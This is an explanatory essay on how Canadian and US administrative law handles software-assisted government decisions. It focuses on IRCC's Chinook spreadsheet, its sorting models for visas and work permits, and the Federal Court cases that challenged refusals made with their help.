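# AI-Assisted Decisions in Public Administration and the Need for Human Judgment: Courts in Canada and the United States

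## How officials' decisions are made and reviewed by courts

In March 2023 Canada's Federal Court heard a challenge from Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian citizen who had been denied a work permit. He blamed artificial intelligence in the form of Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that Canadian immigration officers use to view applications in bulk and compose decisions. The judge ruled against him in *Haghshenas v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023), calling the software irrelevant because an officer had made the decision and the court's job was to ask whether that decision was fair and reasonable.

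Governments in Canada and the United States now use software to sort applications, summarise files, score people and draft refusals. Whether this is compatible with the judicial function depends on what the law already required of officials and of the courts that review their decisions. Most of that law comes from a few leading cases, and the judges who decided them were thinking of people who worked on paper.

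### Officials, agencies and judges

An administrative decision is one in which a government official or agency, not a court, applies a law to a particular person or organisation. *The Standard of Review* (2019), a plain-language summary by Supreme Court of Canada staff, explains that most legal decisions that affect people are administrative. The people who make them are often neither judges nor lawyers.

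An immigration officer is a public servant working for the minister who will defend the decision if it goes to court. The officer reads a file, often without an interview, and records brief notes. *Unreasonable Immigration Refusals on the Rise in Canada* (Creates and Trecroce, 2025) puts new applications and extensions for visitor visas, study permits and work permits at 6.3 million in 2023. The stakes vary, since someone refused a work permit can usually apply again, while someone about to be deported may lose a home and daily contact with their children.

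A benefits agency tends to follow more procedure. A household's income was at stake when the US Social Security system reviewed a disabled worker's benefits in the 1970s. A physician and a trained non-medical evaluator at a state agency sent the worker a questionnaire and collected reports from the worker's doctors. If they were inclined to stop payment, they told the worker why, summarised the evidence and invited a reply. A federal examiner then checked the result. A worker who still disagreed could ask for a new review and then a hearing before an administrative law judge, an agency employee who takes evidence much as a court would.

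Judges are more independent of the government than the officials whose decisions they review. Federal judges in both countries hold office during good behaviour (in Canada until the age of 75), so the executive can appeal a ruling but cannot dismiss the judge who made it. Judges also hear both sides, usually in public, and publish their reasons.

"Judicial function" therefore has two meanings. One is deciding a particular case by applying law to facts after considering what the affected person says, which officials do all the time. In *Baker v. Canada* (1999), the leading Canadian case on fair procedure, the Supreme Court of Canada quoted an English judge's view that what makes a function judicial is "principally the nature of the issue it has to determine", whatever the formal status of the body deciding it. The other is judicial review, in which a court examines whether an administrative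 decision was lawful and normally sends an unlawful decision back instead of remaking it. Software could damage either kind of judging without affecting the other. An officer might stop thinking about the applicant while a court continues to approve well-worded refusals, or might think carefully about the applicant but leave nothing for a court to examine.

### Canada: fairness and reasons

Mavis Baker came to Canada from Jamaica as a visitor in 1981 and stayed. She supported herself as a domestic worker for eleven years and had four children there. The government ordered her deported in 1992. She asked to stay on humanitarian grounds and sent letters from her doctor and a social worker about her recovery from mental illness and her children's dependence on her. An officer named Caden refused her request in a letter that contained no reasons. When her lawyer asked for reasons, the department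 sent the notes of a junior officer, Lorenz, who had summarised the file and recommended a refusal.

The Court held that officials owe a duty of procedural fairness whenever an administrative decision affects a person's rights, privileges or interests. How much fairness they owe depends on five factors, and the Court said the list was open-ended:

1. how closely the decision, and the process for reaching it, resemble those of a court;
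2. the statute, with more protection due where it offers no appeal or where the decision ends the matter;
3. the importance of the decision to the person, with stricter procedure as the impact grows;
4. the person's legitimate expectations, for instance where officials promised a procedure or regularly follow one;
5. the agency's own choice of procedure, which courts respect, particularly where the statute leaves that choice to the agency.

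In Baker's case these pulled in different directions. A humanitarian exemption is a discretionary exception, far from an ordinary court judgment, and the minister had wide freedom over procedure. On the other side, she had no appeal and a great deal to lose. The Court concluded that she had no right to an oral hearing, since she could put her whole case in writing, but that she did have a right to full and fair consideration and to written reasons. (Work permit applicants sit near the bottom of this scale, because foreigners have no unqualified right to enter.)

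Canadian common law had imposed no general duty to explain administrative decisions, but the Court now recognised one where a decision matters greatly to the person or where a statute gives a right of appeal. It accepted Lorenz's notes as reasons, then set the refusal aside because of what was in them. The judgment does not support Creates and Trecroce's claim that the refusal was set aside partly because Baker never got adequate reasons. Lorenz had written the number of Baker's children in capitals and, contrary to the psychiatrist's letter, had linked her illness, her work as a domestic and her family size to a lifetime on welfare. A reasonable observer would have suspected bias. Lorenz also paid too little attention to the children's interests, which made the decision unreasonable as well as unfair.

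The government answered the charge of bias by arguing that Caden was the decision-maker and had merely reviewed a subordinate's recommendation. The Court rejected this defence because the duty of impartiality covers every officer with a significant role in the decision, and a decision is not impartial if the person who prepared the file was not. Lorenz, the subordinate, condensed a file and proposed an outcome for somebody else to sign, which is roughly what much AI-assisted processing does. But courts may not treat a program as they treated Lorenz, because the *Baker* rule is about officers and the test for bias concerns how a person would approach the case. Law360 Canada's *When AI starts making administrative decisions* says it is mostly unresolved whether the right to reasons includes a right to have a human draft them, or at least make the decision.

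### Canada: reasonableness review

Fairness concerns how officials reached a decision. Canadian courts usually review the decision itself for reasonableness, in the form the Supreme Court of Canada set out in *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019). Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to parents who turned out to be Russian spies. The Registrar of Citizenship cancelled his citizenship certificate because she read an exception for the children of diplomats and other employees of foreign governments as covering him. The Court found her reading unreasonable because his parents had never had diplomatic privileges and immunities.

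Courts now presume that the standard of review is reasonableness. They depart from it where the legislature says otherwise, for example by creating an appeal to a court, and for a few kinds of legal question that need a single answer, such as constitutional ones. The presumption does not cover procedural fairness, where the Federal Court generally decides for itself whether the process was fair. A judge reviewing for reasonableness starts from the official's written reasons, tries to understand how the official got from the evidence to the conclusion, and asks whether this is "an internally coherent and rational chain of analysis" that the facts and the law can support. The judge does not ask what he or she would have decided. The challenger has to show that the decision is unreasonable.

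This kind of deference has a disadvantage for the government. If the reasons have a fundamental gap, the court ordinarily may not fill it with better reasons of its own, even where the outcome might have been defensible. An agency also may not give a person reasons that fail to justify the decision and then rely on internal records that the person never saw. According to the Court, the decision-maker must actually have justified the outcome to the person it affects, and it is not enough that someone could justify it.

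The Court also said that writing reasons pushes officials to examine their own thinking more carefully, an effect it called the "discipline of reasons", a phrase it borrowed from an Ontario judge. Software that drafts refusals can weaken this effect, because an officer who picks a paragraph from a menu may produce the same text without that careful thought.

Officials' reasons need not read like a judge's, be perfect or mention every argument. Courts read them alongside the evidence, the applicant's submissions and any public guidelines. Two of the nine judges, Abella and Karakatsanis, thought the majority had still left courts too much room to override experts. In later rulings, courts have continued to press officials to justify their decisions. Mondaq's *Don't just do it—justify it* describes *Pepa v. Canada*, in which the Supreme Court set a decision aside partly because the decision-maker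 had not justified applying the precedents it relied on.

### United States: explanation and due process

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies, requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In the leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the federal road safety agency had not adequately explained its 1981 decision to scrap a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seatbelts. As Pierce (2026) recounts, the agency had failed to consider an alternative to scrapping the rule and had relied on a finding that the evidence contradicted.

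According to The Regulatory Review's *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (2026), a U.S. federal agency must examine the relevant data, connect the facts rationally to its choice and explain that choice satisfactorily. It fails this test if it relies on improper factors or ignores an important aspect of the problem. *State Farm* was about a general rule, but the same statutory test applies when a federal agency decides one person's case. Judges may not overturn a choice merely because they think it unwise. Bolinder (2026) adds that they must first decide, without deferring to the agency, whether Congress gave it the power it used. A Canadian court would usually ask only whether the official's reading of the statute was reasonable.

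The American rule against filling gaps in an agency's reasons is older than the Canadian one. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped the managers of a utility company from profiting on shares they bought during its reorganisation, relying on principles it drew from earlier court decisions. The Supreme Court thought those decisions did not support the Commission's order. The Commission's lawyers offered other grounds, but the Court refused to consider them because it could uphold the order only on the grounds the Commission gave when it made it. The Commission reconsidered, reached the same result for its own reasons, and won in the Supreme Court in 1947. The rule therefore does not guarantee anyone a better outcome, but it does stop government lawyers from later supplying reasoning that an official or a program never gave.

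Many benefit programs are in the hands of state agencies, which the federal Act does not cover. People challenging those decisions in federal court often turn to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before government takes away life, liberty or property. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge*, decided in 1976, the Court set out three things to weigh:

- the private interest at stake;
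- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of it, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits through the procedure described earlier, and argued that he should have had a hearing before the payments stopped. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6–2. Six years before, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it had required such a hearing for welfare recipients, but it reasoned that disability benefits do not depend on financial need and that a worker who eventually won would get back pay. It also thought errors were less likely in disability cases, because they usually depend on medical reports that doctors can put in writing. The Court also gave weight to the fact that the worker's representative could see all the information the agency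 had relied on (FindLaw, 2024).

Because the *Mathews* test is partly about the risk of error, a government could defend a scoring program with evidence that it is more accurate than the staff it replaced. A claimant could reply that nobody can correct a wrong input without seeing it. The accuracy defense is weaker in Canada, at least where the law requires reasons, because a correct outcome does not make up for missing justification.

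### AI-assisted, automated and black-box decisions

An AI-assisted decision is one that an official issues after software has sorted, summarised, scored or drafted part of the work, while an automated decision is one that software issues without an official considering the individual case. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* makes much the same distinction and classes Chinook as a decision-support tool. Zyfi, in slides from the University of Toronto, gives Canada's electronic travel authorisations and some study permit extensions as examples of systems that recommend an outcome or decide in place of a human. In practice, an official who approves every recommendation without reading it is issuing automated decisions, and a court that sees only the official's signature may not be able to tell.

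A system is a black box when the affected person or the court cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Either secrecy or technical complexity can cause this. Even a simple spreadsheet is opaque to an applicant if the government will not say how officers use it. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that, in a 2024 case about Chinook, the answer to how much applicants may learn was "not much at all". A large neural network can be opaque even if its developer publishes all of its billions of numerical settings, because a reader may still be unable to say why it scored one person higher than another. A judge can deal with secrecy by ordering the government to hand over documents, but the documents may explain very little if the obstacle is complexity.

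## What software does in a work permit application

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, uses several software tools on applications for temporary residence, which includes visitor visas, study permits and work permits. Some tools sort applications and approve parts of them, and others search for signs of fraud. Chinook helps officers read applications and write up decisions. Which tools IRCC uses on an application depends on the kind of permit and whether the applicant is already in Canada.

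Every applicant must be eligible and admissible. Eligibility means that the person meets the requirements of the permit, which usually include being likely to leave when it expires. Admissibility means that nothing else, such as a criminal record or a false statement, bars the person from Canada. Software now approves eligibility in some simple cases, while officers decide admissibility in nearly all of them.

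### Sorting and automatic approval

When someone living in Canada applies to extend a work permit, the form and supporting documents go into the Global Case Management System (GCMS), the main case database of Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC). A sorting tool compares the data with a set of rules. According to IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), most of the data comes from the applicant, but the tool also uses medical examinations, border enforcement records, and information from police forces and foreign governments, chiefly those of the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

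If the file counts as routine, the tool records in GCMS that the applicant is eligible, and an officer then checks admissibility and makes the final decision. Otherwise, the tool sorts the file into a tier by complexity, and an officer assesses the whole application. IRCC's *Automation tools to improve processing for work permit extensions and PGWPs* notes that the officer may still find the applicant eligible. The tool cannot refuse an application or recommend a refusal.

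Officers also receive a spreadsheet with each application's sorting result and key information from the file. The department trains them not to let the result influence them and states in the user manual that the tiers do not indicate risk. But IRCC acknowledges that the sorting criteria include known admissibility concerns, so an officer could reasonably guess that something in a complex-tier file had raised a concern. Staff monitor whether officers reach the same positive eligibility findings as the tool. This should catch mistaken approvals, but it would probably miss a tendency to be stricter with other applicants.

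For visitor visas, the department keeps more from its officers. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares IRCC's assessment of the visitor visa system with applicants' posts on Reddit, and reports that officers are told neither the sorting rules nor the system's analysis of a file. An officer who has to assess eligibility can presumably still tell that the software did not approve it. IRCC seems aware of this, since its *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, describes training officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse.

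In *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*, the immigration lawyer Pushkar Prehar describes a chart that another lawyer obtained through an access-to-information request. The chart shows tiers of low, medium and high complexity, and eligibility in the low tier appears to be approved automatically. Prehar objects that approving eligibility is already an interim decision and that outsiders do not know how the tool reaches it.

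IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* shows how much the arrangements differ between types of application:

| Application | Who or what produced the rules | What software can do without an officer |
|---|---|---|
| Work permit extension or post-graduation work permit | Officers | Approve eligibility |
| International Experience Canada work permit (mostly for young people) | Officers | Approve eligibility |
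| Global Skills Strategy work permit | Officers | Assign the file to an officer |
| Study permit | Officers | Assign the file to an officer |
| Visitor visa sought from abroad | Officers and advanced analytics | Approve eligibility |
| Electronic travel authorisation | Officers | Approve the whole application |

Decisions on travel authorisations are therefore sometimes fully automated, but only when the application is approved. Apart from a temporary measure for Ukrainians, IRCC lists no automatic approval for other kinds of work permit.

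### Where machine learning comes in

"Advanced analytics" is the department's name for techniques that find patterns in data. In the visitor visa system, it means machine learning, in which software derives rules from past examples so that people don't have to write them all.

Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration* summarises government records about the first version, which handled applications from China. IRCC's Beijing office wrote one set of rules. A statistics program produced a second set by comparing millions of combinations of applicants' characteristics with the outcomes of past applications. When a combination led to the same outcome reliably enough, the program turned it into a rule.

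These rules form a decision tree, a series of either-or questions about the applicant that takes each file to exactly one endpoint. The department has disclosed at least one relevant characteristic. Routine files include those of certain people whom Canada had approved to visit in the previous ten years (IRCC, 2022). The Bellissimo Law Group told a parliamentary committee that the officers' own rules remove complex cases before the model sorts the rest.

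IRCC began using such models for China and India in 2018 and extended them to all other countries in January 2022. By then they had helped to process more than a million visitor visa applications, and the department said they made work on routine files 87% faster. That figure excludes complicated files and does not measure an applicant's total wait.

When Canada's National Research Council reviewed the visitor visa model, it suggested experimenting with more complex methods, including neural networks, but Das and colleagues report that IRCC kept decision trees because they were easier to explain. The council also endorsed retraining the model every three months. This is compatible with the government's statement to Parliament that its systems "do not use opaque AI" and do not learn automatically (openparliament.ca, 2024), because staff use past decisions to produce a fixed set of rules and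 later replace it with another. A judge could follow such a tree if the government disclosed it, so the model is a black box to applicants mainly because it is kept secret.

A model trained on officers' past decisions can also reproduce their prejudices, a concern the Bellissimo Law Group raised with the committee. Because the software can only approve applications, the harm would be indirect. Members of a disfavoured group would get fewer automatic approvals and more scrutiny from officers, and perhaps longer waits.

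An Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire that departments complete under the federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a written answer to a member of Parliament, lists seven of these assessments and states which systems used AI. The department said that four did: the visitor visa system, a similar system for visitors extending their stay, one for spouses applying in Canada, and a fraud detection tool. It said that the work permit extension tool, whose rules came entirely from staff, did not use AI.

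The department's answers about the work permit tool are a little hard to reconcile. It agreed that the stakes of the decisions were very high and that the system would make assessments requiring judgement or discretion. But it predicted "little to no impact" on people's rights, health and economic interests, because the tool only sorts files and approves eligibility. The overall result was level 2 out of 4. This reasoning gives little weight to applicants whom the tool does not approve. In the Reddit posts that Das and colleagues studied, applicants worried about delay itself, including one with a time-sensitive job offer.

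In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security publishes an inventory of AI uses at its agencies, including U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services, which decides applications for work authorisation. The inventory gives each use a short entry, whereas the Canadian assessment of the visitor visa system contains more than a hundred questions.

### Searching for fraud

Officers wrote the rules of the work permit sorting tools, but machine learning can still affect a work permit application through the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, which IRCC piloted in 2020 and 2021. This tool finds patterns in old applications in which officers confirmed fraud or other misuse, then looks for the same patterns in new applications for temporary residence.

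The tool's results go to a risk assessment unit, whose staff decide whether to investigate further, for example by asking the issuer of a document whether it is genuine. According to IRCC's *Tools that protect the security of our immigration system*, the officer processing the application sees only the result of that check, not whether the tool prompted it.

This separation reduces the risk that an officer will refuse someone merely because a computer flagged the file. It has less effect on who gets checked. If the units investigate people who fit a pattern more often than they investigate others, they will probably find more fraud among them even if both groups commit fraud at the same rate, and those findings could then strengthen the pattern.

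Chinook may also show officers "risk indicators", which are warnings about a trend or a particular factor of concern. Experienced officers submit these indicators for entry, according to IRCC's *CIMM* (2024), a briefing for the House of Commons immigration committee. Officers can also add keywords that help an applicant, such as one that marks a trip to a wedding for faster processing. If an application has no indicators or keywords, GCMS shows "N/A".

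In *Mehrara v. Canada*, a challenge to a study permit refusal, the Federal Court (2024) found that some risk indicators can come from the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool. The judge thought problematic indicators could raise concerns about bias, but noted evidence of a firewall and an anti-bias process between the tool and Chinook. The applicant's file had no indicator, and the officer testified that she did not know what risk indicators were. IRCC will not release keywords linked to investigations and risk profiles because they could help people commit fraud. It also keeps no global statistics on the use of indicators, so it is hard to know how often flagged applications are refused.

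### Reading and refusing applications in Chinook

Most of the litigation has been about Chinook, a tool that runs in Microsoft Excel, copies information from GCMS and puts it in one place. IRCC introduced it in March 2018 because officers working directly in GCMS had to load one screen after another, which was slow in offices with poor internet connections. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Chinook*, an officer can display up to 1,000 files together.

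Officers read applications in Module 3, which has columns for facts such as age and marital status. They can open the applicant's documents at the same time. According to IRCC's *Processing aids*, Chinook can also display notes from the department's automated tools, such as a note that the applicant is a minor or has another application open. Officers may therefore be reading the output of an AI system even though the spreadsheet itself does not use AI.

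The officer records the decision in Module 4, which offers ready-made reasons for refusal that the officer can adapt. When an officer opens Chinook, a message warns that the tool does not replace reviewing documents. As quoted by Meurrens Law, the message also tells officers to write an individual note if the generated text does not reflect their reasons. Chinook then sends the decision and any refusal reasons to GCMS. Officers can also make temporary "working notes", which the government's evidence compared to reminders. These do not go into GCMS, and the department deletes them daily.

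Fatemah Mehrara's file is an example of what reaches the permanent record. Mehrara, a 38-year-old Iranian, wanted to take a management course in Canada before restarting her production business, which had stopped during the pandemic. The officer wrote in the notes that bringing her child would weaken her ties to Iran and that the course was not a logical step in her career. The notes also recorded that the officer had processed the file with the assistance of "Chinook 3+". The judge found the refusal unreasonable because it did not address her detailed explanation, but did not find that error sufficiently connected to the software.

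A refusal letter may reveal less than the GCMS notes do. Das and colleagues quote a Reddit user whose friend had applied for a transit visa for a layover of about four hours. The friend reported having C$1,500 for the stop, but the letter gave insufficient assets as a reason for refusal. It did not explain what would have been enough, so the user asked on Reddit. Meurrens Law advises refused applicants to obtain the notes, partly because they often show whether an officer used such software.

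Chinook makes officers faster. A sample study of overseas offices in December 2020 found efficiency gains of 18–30%, and IRCC elsewhere reports an increase of up to 35% in applications processed, depending on the office. The department attributes the gain to less time spent waiting for screens to load and denies that reviews have become less thorough. That may be true, but the figures don't measure how much of each file officers read.

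### Whether Chinook is AI

IRCC has always said that Chinook contains no AI and neither makes nor recommends decisions. In *Haghshenas*, the work permit case from March 2023, however, the judge accepted that AI had assembled input for the decision. Prehar notes that the government had not contradicted the applicant's claims about the software and that nobody had explained to the judge how it worked.

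In its 2024 committee briefing, the department complains that several Federal Court decisions link Chinook to AI. It then cites *Haghshenas* with approval for the conclusion that an officer's use of the tool is irrelevant.

The judge in *Mehrara* had much more evidence, including a 1,105-page affidavit from Will Tao, an immigration lawyer who studies automation in government, and testimony from the officer. He gave no weight to the argumentative parts of the affidavit. He concluded that Chinook was essentially an information management system and that, at least in its current form, it did not influence officers by reworking or characterising the evidence. Administrative Law Matters also expresses doubt that Chinook should count as AI.

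IRCC seems to be right about this. But whether the software is called AI matters less than the argument over it suggests, because even an ordinary spreadsheet can leave out an important fact, and a ready-made paragraph can misdescribe an application. The Bellissimo Law Group (2026) argues that sorting systems, risk indicators, case summaries and refusal templates can all shape a decision that a human signs. IRCC also carries out an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for automated systems that support officers' decisions, whether or not they use AI. It agreed to do one for Chinook and expected to finish in autumn 2023, but its list of tools still shows the assessment as "in progress".

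### The 2026 AI strategy

IRCC published its first AI strategy in February 2026 (Moosapeta and Shank, 2026, *Canada’s immigration department has published its first-ever AI strategy*). IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* mostly sets out rules for technology the department had been using for years. The strategy reports that automation based on machine-generated rules has assessed more than 7 million applications across the department's programs. Another AI system sorts about 4 million emails a year.

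The strategy divides future uses by risk. Administrative tasks are low risk, and the department wants to adopt AI for them faster. Tools that inform decision-makers, for instance by spotting anomalies or recommending options, are medium risk and need case-by-case approval. The department will experiment with more autonomous systems but has no current plan to adopt them.

The strategy commits the department to avoiding black-box models to decide individual applications, because applicants are entitled to a meaningful explanation. It also rules out tools that refuse applications or recommend refusal. It describes systems that keep learning on their own as generally unsuitable for administrative decisions, since their logic can be hard to explain or reproduce.

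The limits on generative AI are less definite. Under the strategy, employees may experiment with public tools for research, brainstorming and summarising, but may not enter personal or protected information. The department promises to label AI-generated output and to check any that it uses in administrative processes. In the February 2026 briefing for the minister, IRCC states more firmly that it does not allow generative AI tools such as ChatGPT "in support of decision-making on client applications".

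The same briefing lists creating summaries among the department's uses of generative AI, but doesn't specify what is summarised. It also announces an internal chatbot, launched in early 2026, to help employees write, summarise and analyse. The scope of the prohibition therefore depends on what counts as supporting a decision. The strategy classes both sorting applications and creating summaries as administrative tasks that are "not part of the decision-making process". This is hard to reconcile with *Baker*, where the Court found that Lorenz played a significant role in the decision by writing a summary and recommendation.

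## Who made the decision, the official or the software

Canada's immigration regulations assign work permit decisions to officers, who must issue a permit if, "following an examination", the applicant meets the requirements. If a program makes the decision and an officer only signs it, a refusal may be unlawful even if its reasons look sensible. According to *Aye-Aye to AI*, a bulletin from the law firm Fasken, *Haghshenas* was the first reported Canadian decision on whether officials may use AI to help them make decisions.

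### The elevator business

Majid Haghshenas wanted to start a company in British Columbia that would install and service elevators and escalators. In October 2021 he applied for a work permit under C11, a category for entrepreneurs and self-employed people. Applicants do not need the usual government assessment of how hiring a foreigner would affect the labour market, but they must show that their work would bring Canada a significant benefit. An officer at the Canadian embassy in Ankara refused his application in March 2022.

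The officer's notes, which the Federal Court reproduced in full, were fairly specific. Haghshenas planned to hire one mechanic and one engineer, and to pay the engineer less than the provincial average. He forecast a first-year profit of more than $540,000 but gave no evidence of clients. He had budgeted for an office but not a warehouse, and had not shown that the company had finished registering as a licensed contractor. The officer concluded that the plan would not significantly benefit Canada and that Haghshenas might not leave when his permit ran out.

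Haghshenas argued in court that the process was unfair because the officer had reached the decision with the help of AI, after a delay of nearly five months. He also argued that no decision made with Chinook could be reasonable until someone explained to everyone concerned how machine learning had replaced human input and how this affected outcomes. He described Chinook as AI generated by Microsoft, but the immigration department had built it in Microsoft Excel.

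Justice Henry Brown dismissed the case three days after the hearing. On the evidence, he wrote, a visa officer, not software, had made the decision. He accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, but he thought the court's job was to judge whether the decision was reasonable in light of the record. Doing anything else, he wrote, "would elevate process over substance". He gave essentially the same answer to the second argument.

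Brown was probably right that an officer, not the software, refused Haghshenas's application. Chinook offers officers ready-made reasons for refusal, but the remarks about warehouse space and contractor licences almost certainly came from somebody who had read the business plan. Brown was also right that using a tool does not in itself make a decision unlawful, since no court would set aside a refusal just because the officer had used a calculator.

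His reasoning is troubling because it would also apply to much worse cases. He answered an argument about fairness with the test for reasonableness, but a sensible outcome does not cure an unfair process. "Process over substance" would have been a poor answer to Mavis Baker, who won partly because a junior officer who had not signed her refusal appeared biased.

The statement that an officer made the decision also assumes what Haghshenas disputed. He claimed that software had taken over some of the officer's judgment, and one would expect an officer's name on the file either way. Brown cited no testimony from the officer and no technical evidence about Chinook. He relied on a presumption that officers have considered all the evidence before them. Judges developed that presumption for people reading files, and it is a reasonable way to prevent repeated complaints that an officer failed to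 mention some document. It is much less useful when the dispute is about whether the officer read the file at all.

Brown was probably mistaken that AI had assembled the input, but the mistake makes the ruling broader, because a government lawyer could now cite *Haghshenas* to defend a system that does use AI to select or summarise evidence. Fasken notes that courts may still have to decide how much human involvement a decision needs before it counts as "human-made".

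### Fettering and delegation

Canadian law already had two rules that would have fitted the dispute better, one against fettering discretion and one against unlawful delegation. An official fetters discretion by letting a fixed rule, or another person or thing, settle a choice that the law left to the official. In *Maple Lodge Farms v. Canada* (1982), a case about permits to import chicken, the Supreme Court of Canada said that a minister may publish guidelines but may not treat them as binding. Unlawful delegation means handing the choice to someone the law has not authorised to make it.

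The rules against fettering discretion and delegating decisions can both readily apply to software. An officer who refused every applicant with a risk indicator would be fettering their discretion. An officer who signed whatever refusal a program proposed would in substance be delegating the decision, even if the paperwork looked normal. A judge would need to know how the officer had used the program to rule on either complaint, so the use of software is sometimes relevant.

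The delegation argument faces an obstacle that Brown did not mention. Canada's Immigration and Refugee Protection Act allows an officer to use an automated system to make a decision if the minister has made that system available. That makes it hard to argue that relying on software is in itself unlawful delegation. But the Act still treats the officer as the person who uses the system, and it does not obviously permit the officer to follow the system blindly. Fettering is probably the stronger argument. As the law student Albertson Otchengco recounts, the applicants in *Mehrara* made that argument in 2024, though the judge set aside their refusals for other reasons.

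### What applicants had to prove

Afzal Raja had owned a Pakistani restaurant in Iran for about thirty years and applied for a C11 work permit to open one in Georgina, Ontario. An officer refused his application. In *Raja v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023), Raja, who had the same lawyer as Haghshenas, argued before the Federal Court of Canada that Chinook extracted data from many applications at once and generated notes in "a fraction of the time" a proper review would take, so nobody had adequately assessed his application.

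Justice Shirzad Ahmed rejected this in May 2023, two months after *Haghshenas*, but he accepted that the software could matter. Raja had been free to show how Chinook made the process unfair in his own case, Ahmed wrote, but had offered no evidence that it did. This rule is better than Brown's because it treats the software's role as a question of fact, which an applicant can win with the right evidence. The government's lawyers had suggested that such evidence might show that the tool had caused the officer to omit a key consideration or had deprived Raja of the right to have his case heard.

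Ahmed's other point, that Chinook "is not intended to process, assess evidence, or make decisions", was less convincing. Raja was complaining about how officers used the tool, and what its designers intended is weak evidence of that. The officer had also wrongly written that Raja was not listed as a director of his company. Ahmed considered this mistake minor because the refusal rested on several other grounds. A hurried person could make the same mistake without software, so it doesn't show that Chinook was at fault, though it might have justified asking how the officer had read the file.

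In *Shirkavand*, a 2023 ruling quoted on vLex's page for *Zargar v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), the court also declined to rule out that using the program could raise fairness issues, but held that an applicant needed to show more than the fact that it was used.

Farzad Farshid, a 26-year-old Iranian with a degree in computer engineering, applied for a study permit to take a diploma in computer systems technology in Toronto. The officer thought the course was redundant given his education and experience. Farshid made the more specific allegation that notes in the GCMS database showed that "Chinook 3+" had made the decision before the officer opened the file.

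If true, that would seem to be nearly as strong as such evidence can get. Justice Allyson Whyte Nowak dealt with it in one paragraph of the Federal Court of Canada's *Farshid v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2024). She found the significance of the observation "far from clear" and thought it invited speculation. She wrote that none of this changed the court's role, citing *Haghshenas*. She then upheld the refusal, partly because the job Farshid's employer promised him after the course closely matched one he had already held.

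What Farshid saw may have an innocent explanation. Officers can read and decide applications in Chinook, so GCMS might record a person's decision before it records anyone opening the file. The officer could easily have clarified this in a short sworn statement, or the department could have explained the entries. Whyte Nowak was right that the notes alone led to speculation, but the department could have ended it much more easily than Farshid could.

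By the end of 2024, the burden of proof had become fairly clear. Torkin Manes' *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made with AI*, another law firm's summary, describes *Espinosa Cotacachi v. Canada*, in which an officer refused a woman an open work permit. She argued that the officer had decided too quickly and had given similar reasons for refusing her and her relatives, which showed that the officer had not considered the applications and had improperly delegated the decision to AI. She also argued that the use of Chinook was completely opaque and therefore unfair.

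The court replied that the family had relied on the same supporting documents, and that it would have been more worrying if the reasons had differed, which is a good answer to the point about similarity. On her other points, the court wanted "clear evidence" but found only speculation, and it cited earlier rulings including *Haghshenas*, *Raja* and the Federal Court of Canada's *Jamali v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023). Its reply to her complaint about opacity is a little circular. She could not see how the officer had used Chinook, so she could only speculate about how it worked.

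*Pjetracaj v. Canada* (2025) followed the same approach. The applicant argued that the presumption that officers consider all the evidence should not apply to an officer who used Chinook. The court disagreed, and also found no evidence that the officer had used Chinook. Torkin Manes asks whether "clear evidence" is becoming a higher standard of proof. This is doubtful, since the Supreme Court of Canada held in *F.H. v. McDougall* (2008) that civil cases have only one standard, the balance of probabilities, which always requires clear and convincing evidence. The practical difficulty remains even under the ordinary standard.

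An applicant therefore has to prove that the officer used the software, that it affected the application, and that this made the decision unfair or unreasonable. Torkin Manes suggests hiring technical experts and questioning the decision-maker. Few people would pay for that to challenge a work permit refusal when they could apply again. Courts have reason to be cautious, because the department processes millions of applications a year and ordering an inquiry into the software whenever someone was suspicious would take up most of a judge's time. But this means a court will rarely learn how the software affected a decision unless the government chooses to explain it.

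A single refusal reveals little about an officer's habits, so evidence about many applications might help. Applicants have not had much success with this approach either. Yazdani (2026), in *The Federal Court's dismissal of repetitive challenges to C-11 work permit refusals*, reports that the court rejected a claim of "mass refusal" in another entrepreneur's case in January 2026.

### The *Morgan* cases

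American law has had a rule about absent decision-makers since the 1930s. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Agriculture, had signed an order setting maximum fees for firms that sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The firms alleged that he had done so without hearing or reading the evidence or considering their arguments, and that he knew only what his staff had told him.

In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an official would deny firms the "full hearing" promised by statute if he decided their case without considering the evidence. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear." Subordinates could collect, sift and analyse the evidence, but the official who made the findings had to consider and appraise the evidence that justified them.

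The firms then had the chance to question Wallace. The record contained more than 10,000 pages of testimony, and he said he had dipped into it to get its drift. He had mostly relied on the firms' brief and a transcript of the oral argument. In 1938 the Supreme Court threw out his order on the different ground that the government had never properly told the firms what it was claiming against them.

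Wallace set the fees again, the firms sued again, and their lawyers questioned him at length about how he had studied the record and consulted his staff. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court said that he should never have been questioned this way, because courts should not probe an official's mental processes. Justice Felix Frankfurter compared Wallace to a judge, who may not be cross-examined about how he reached a decision.

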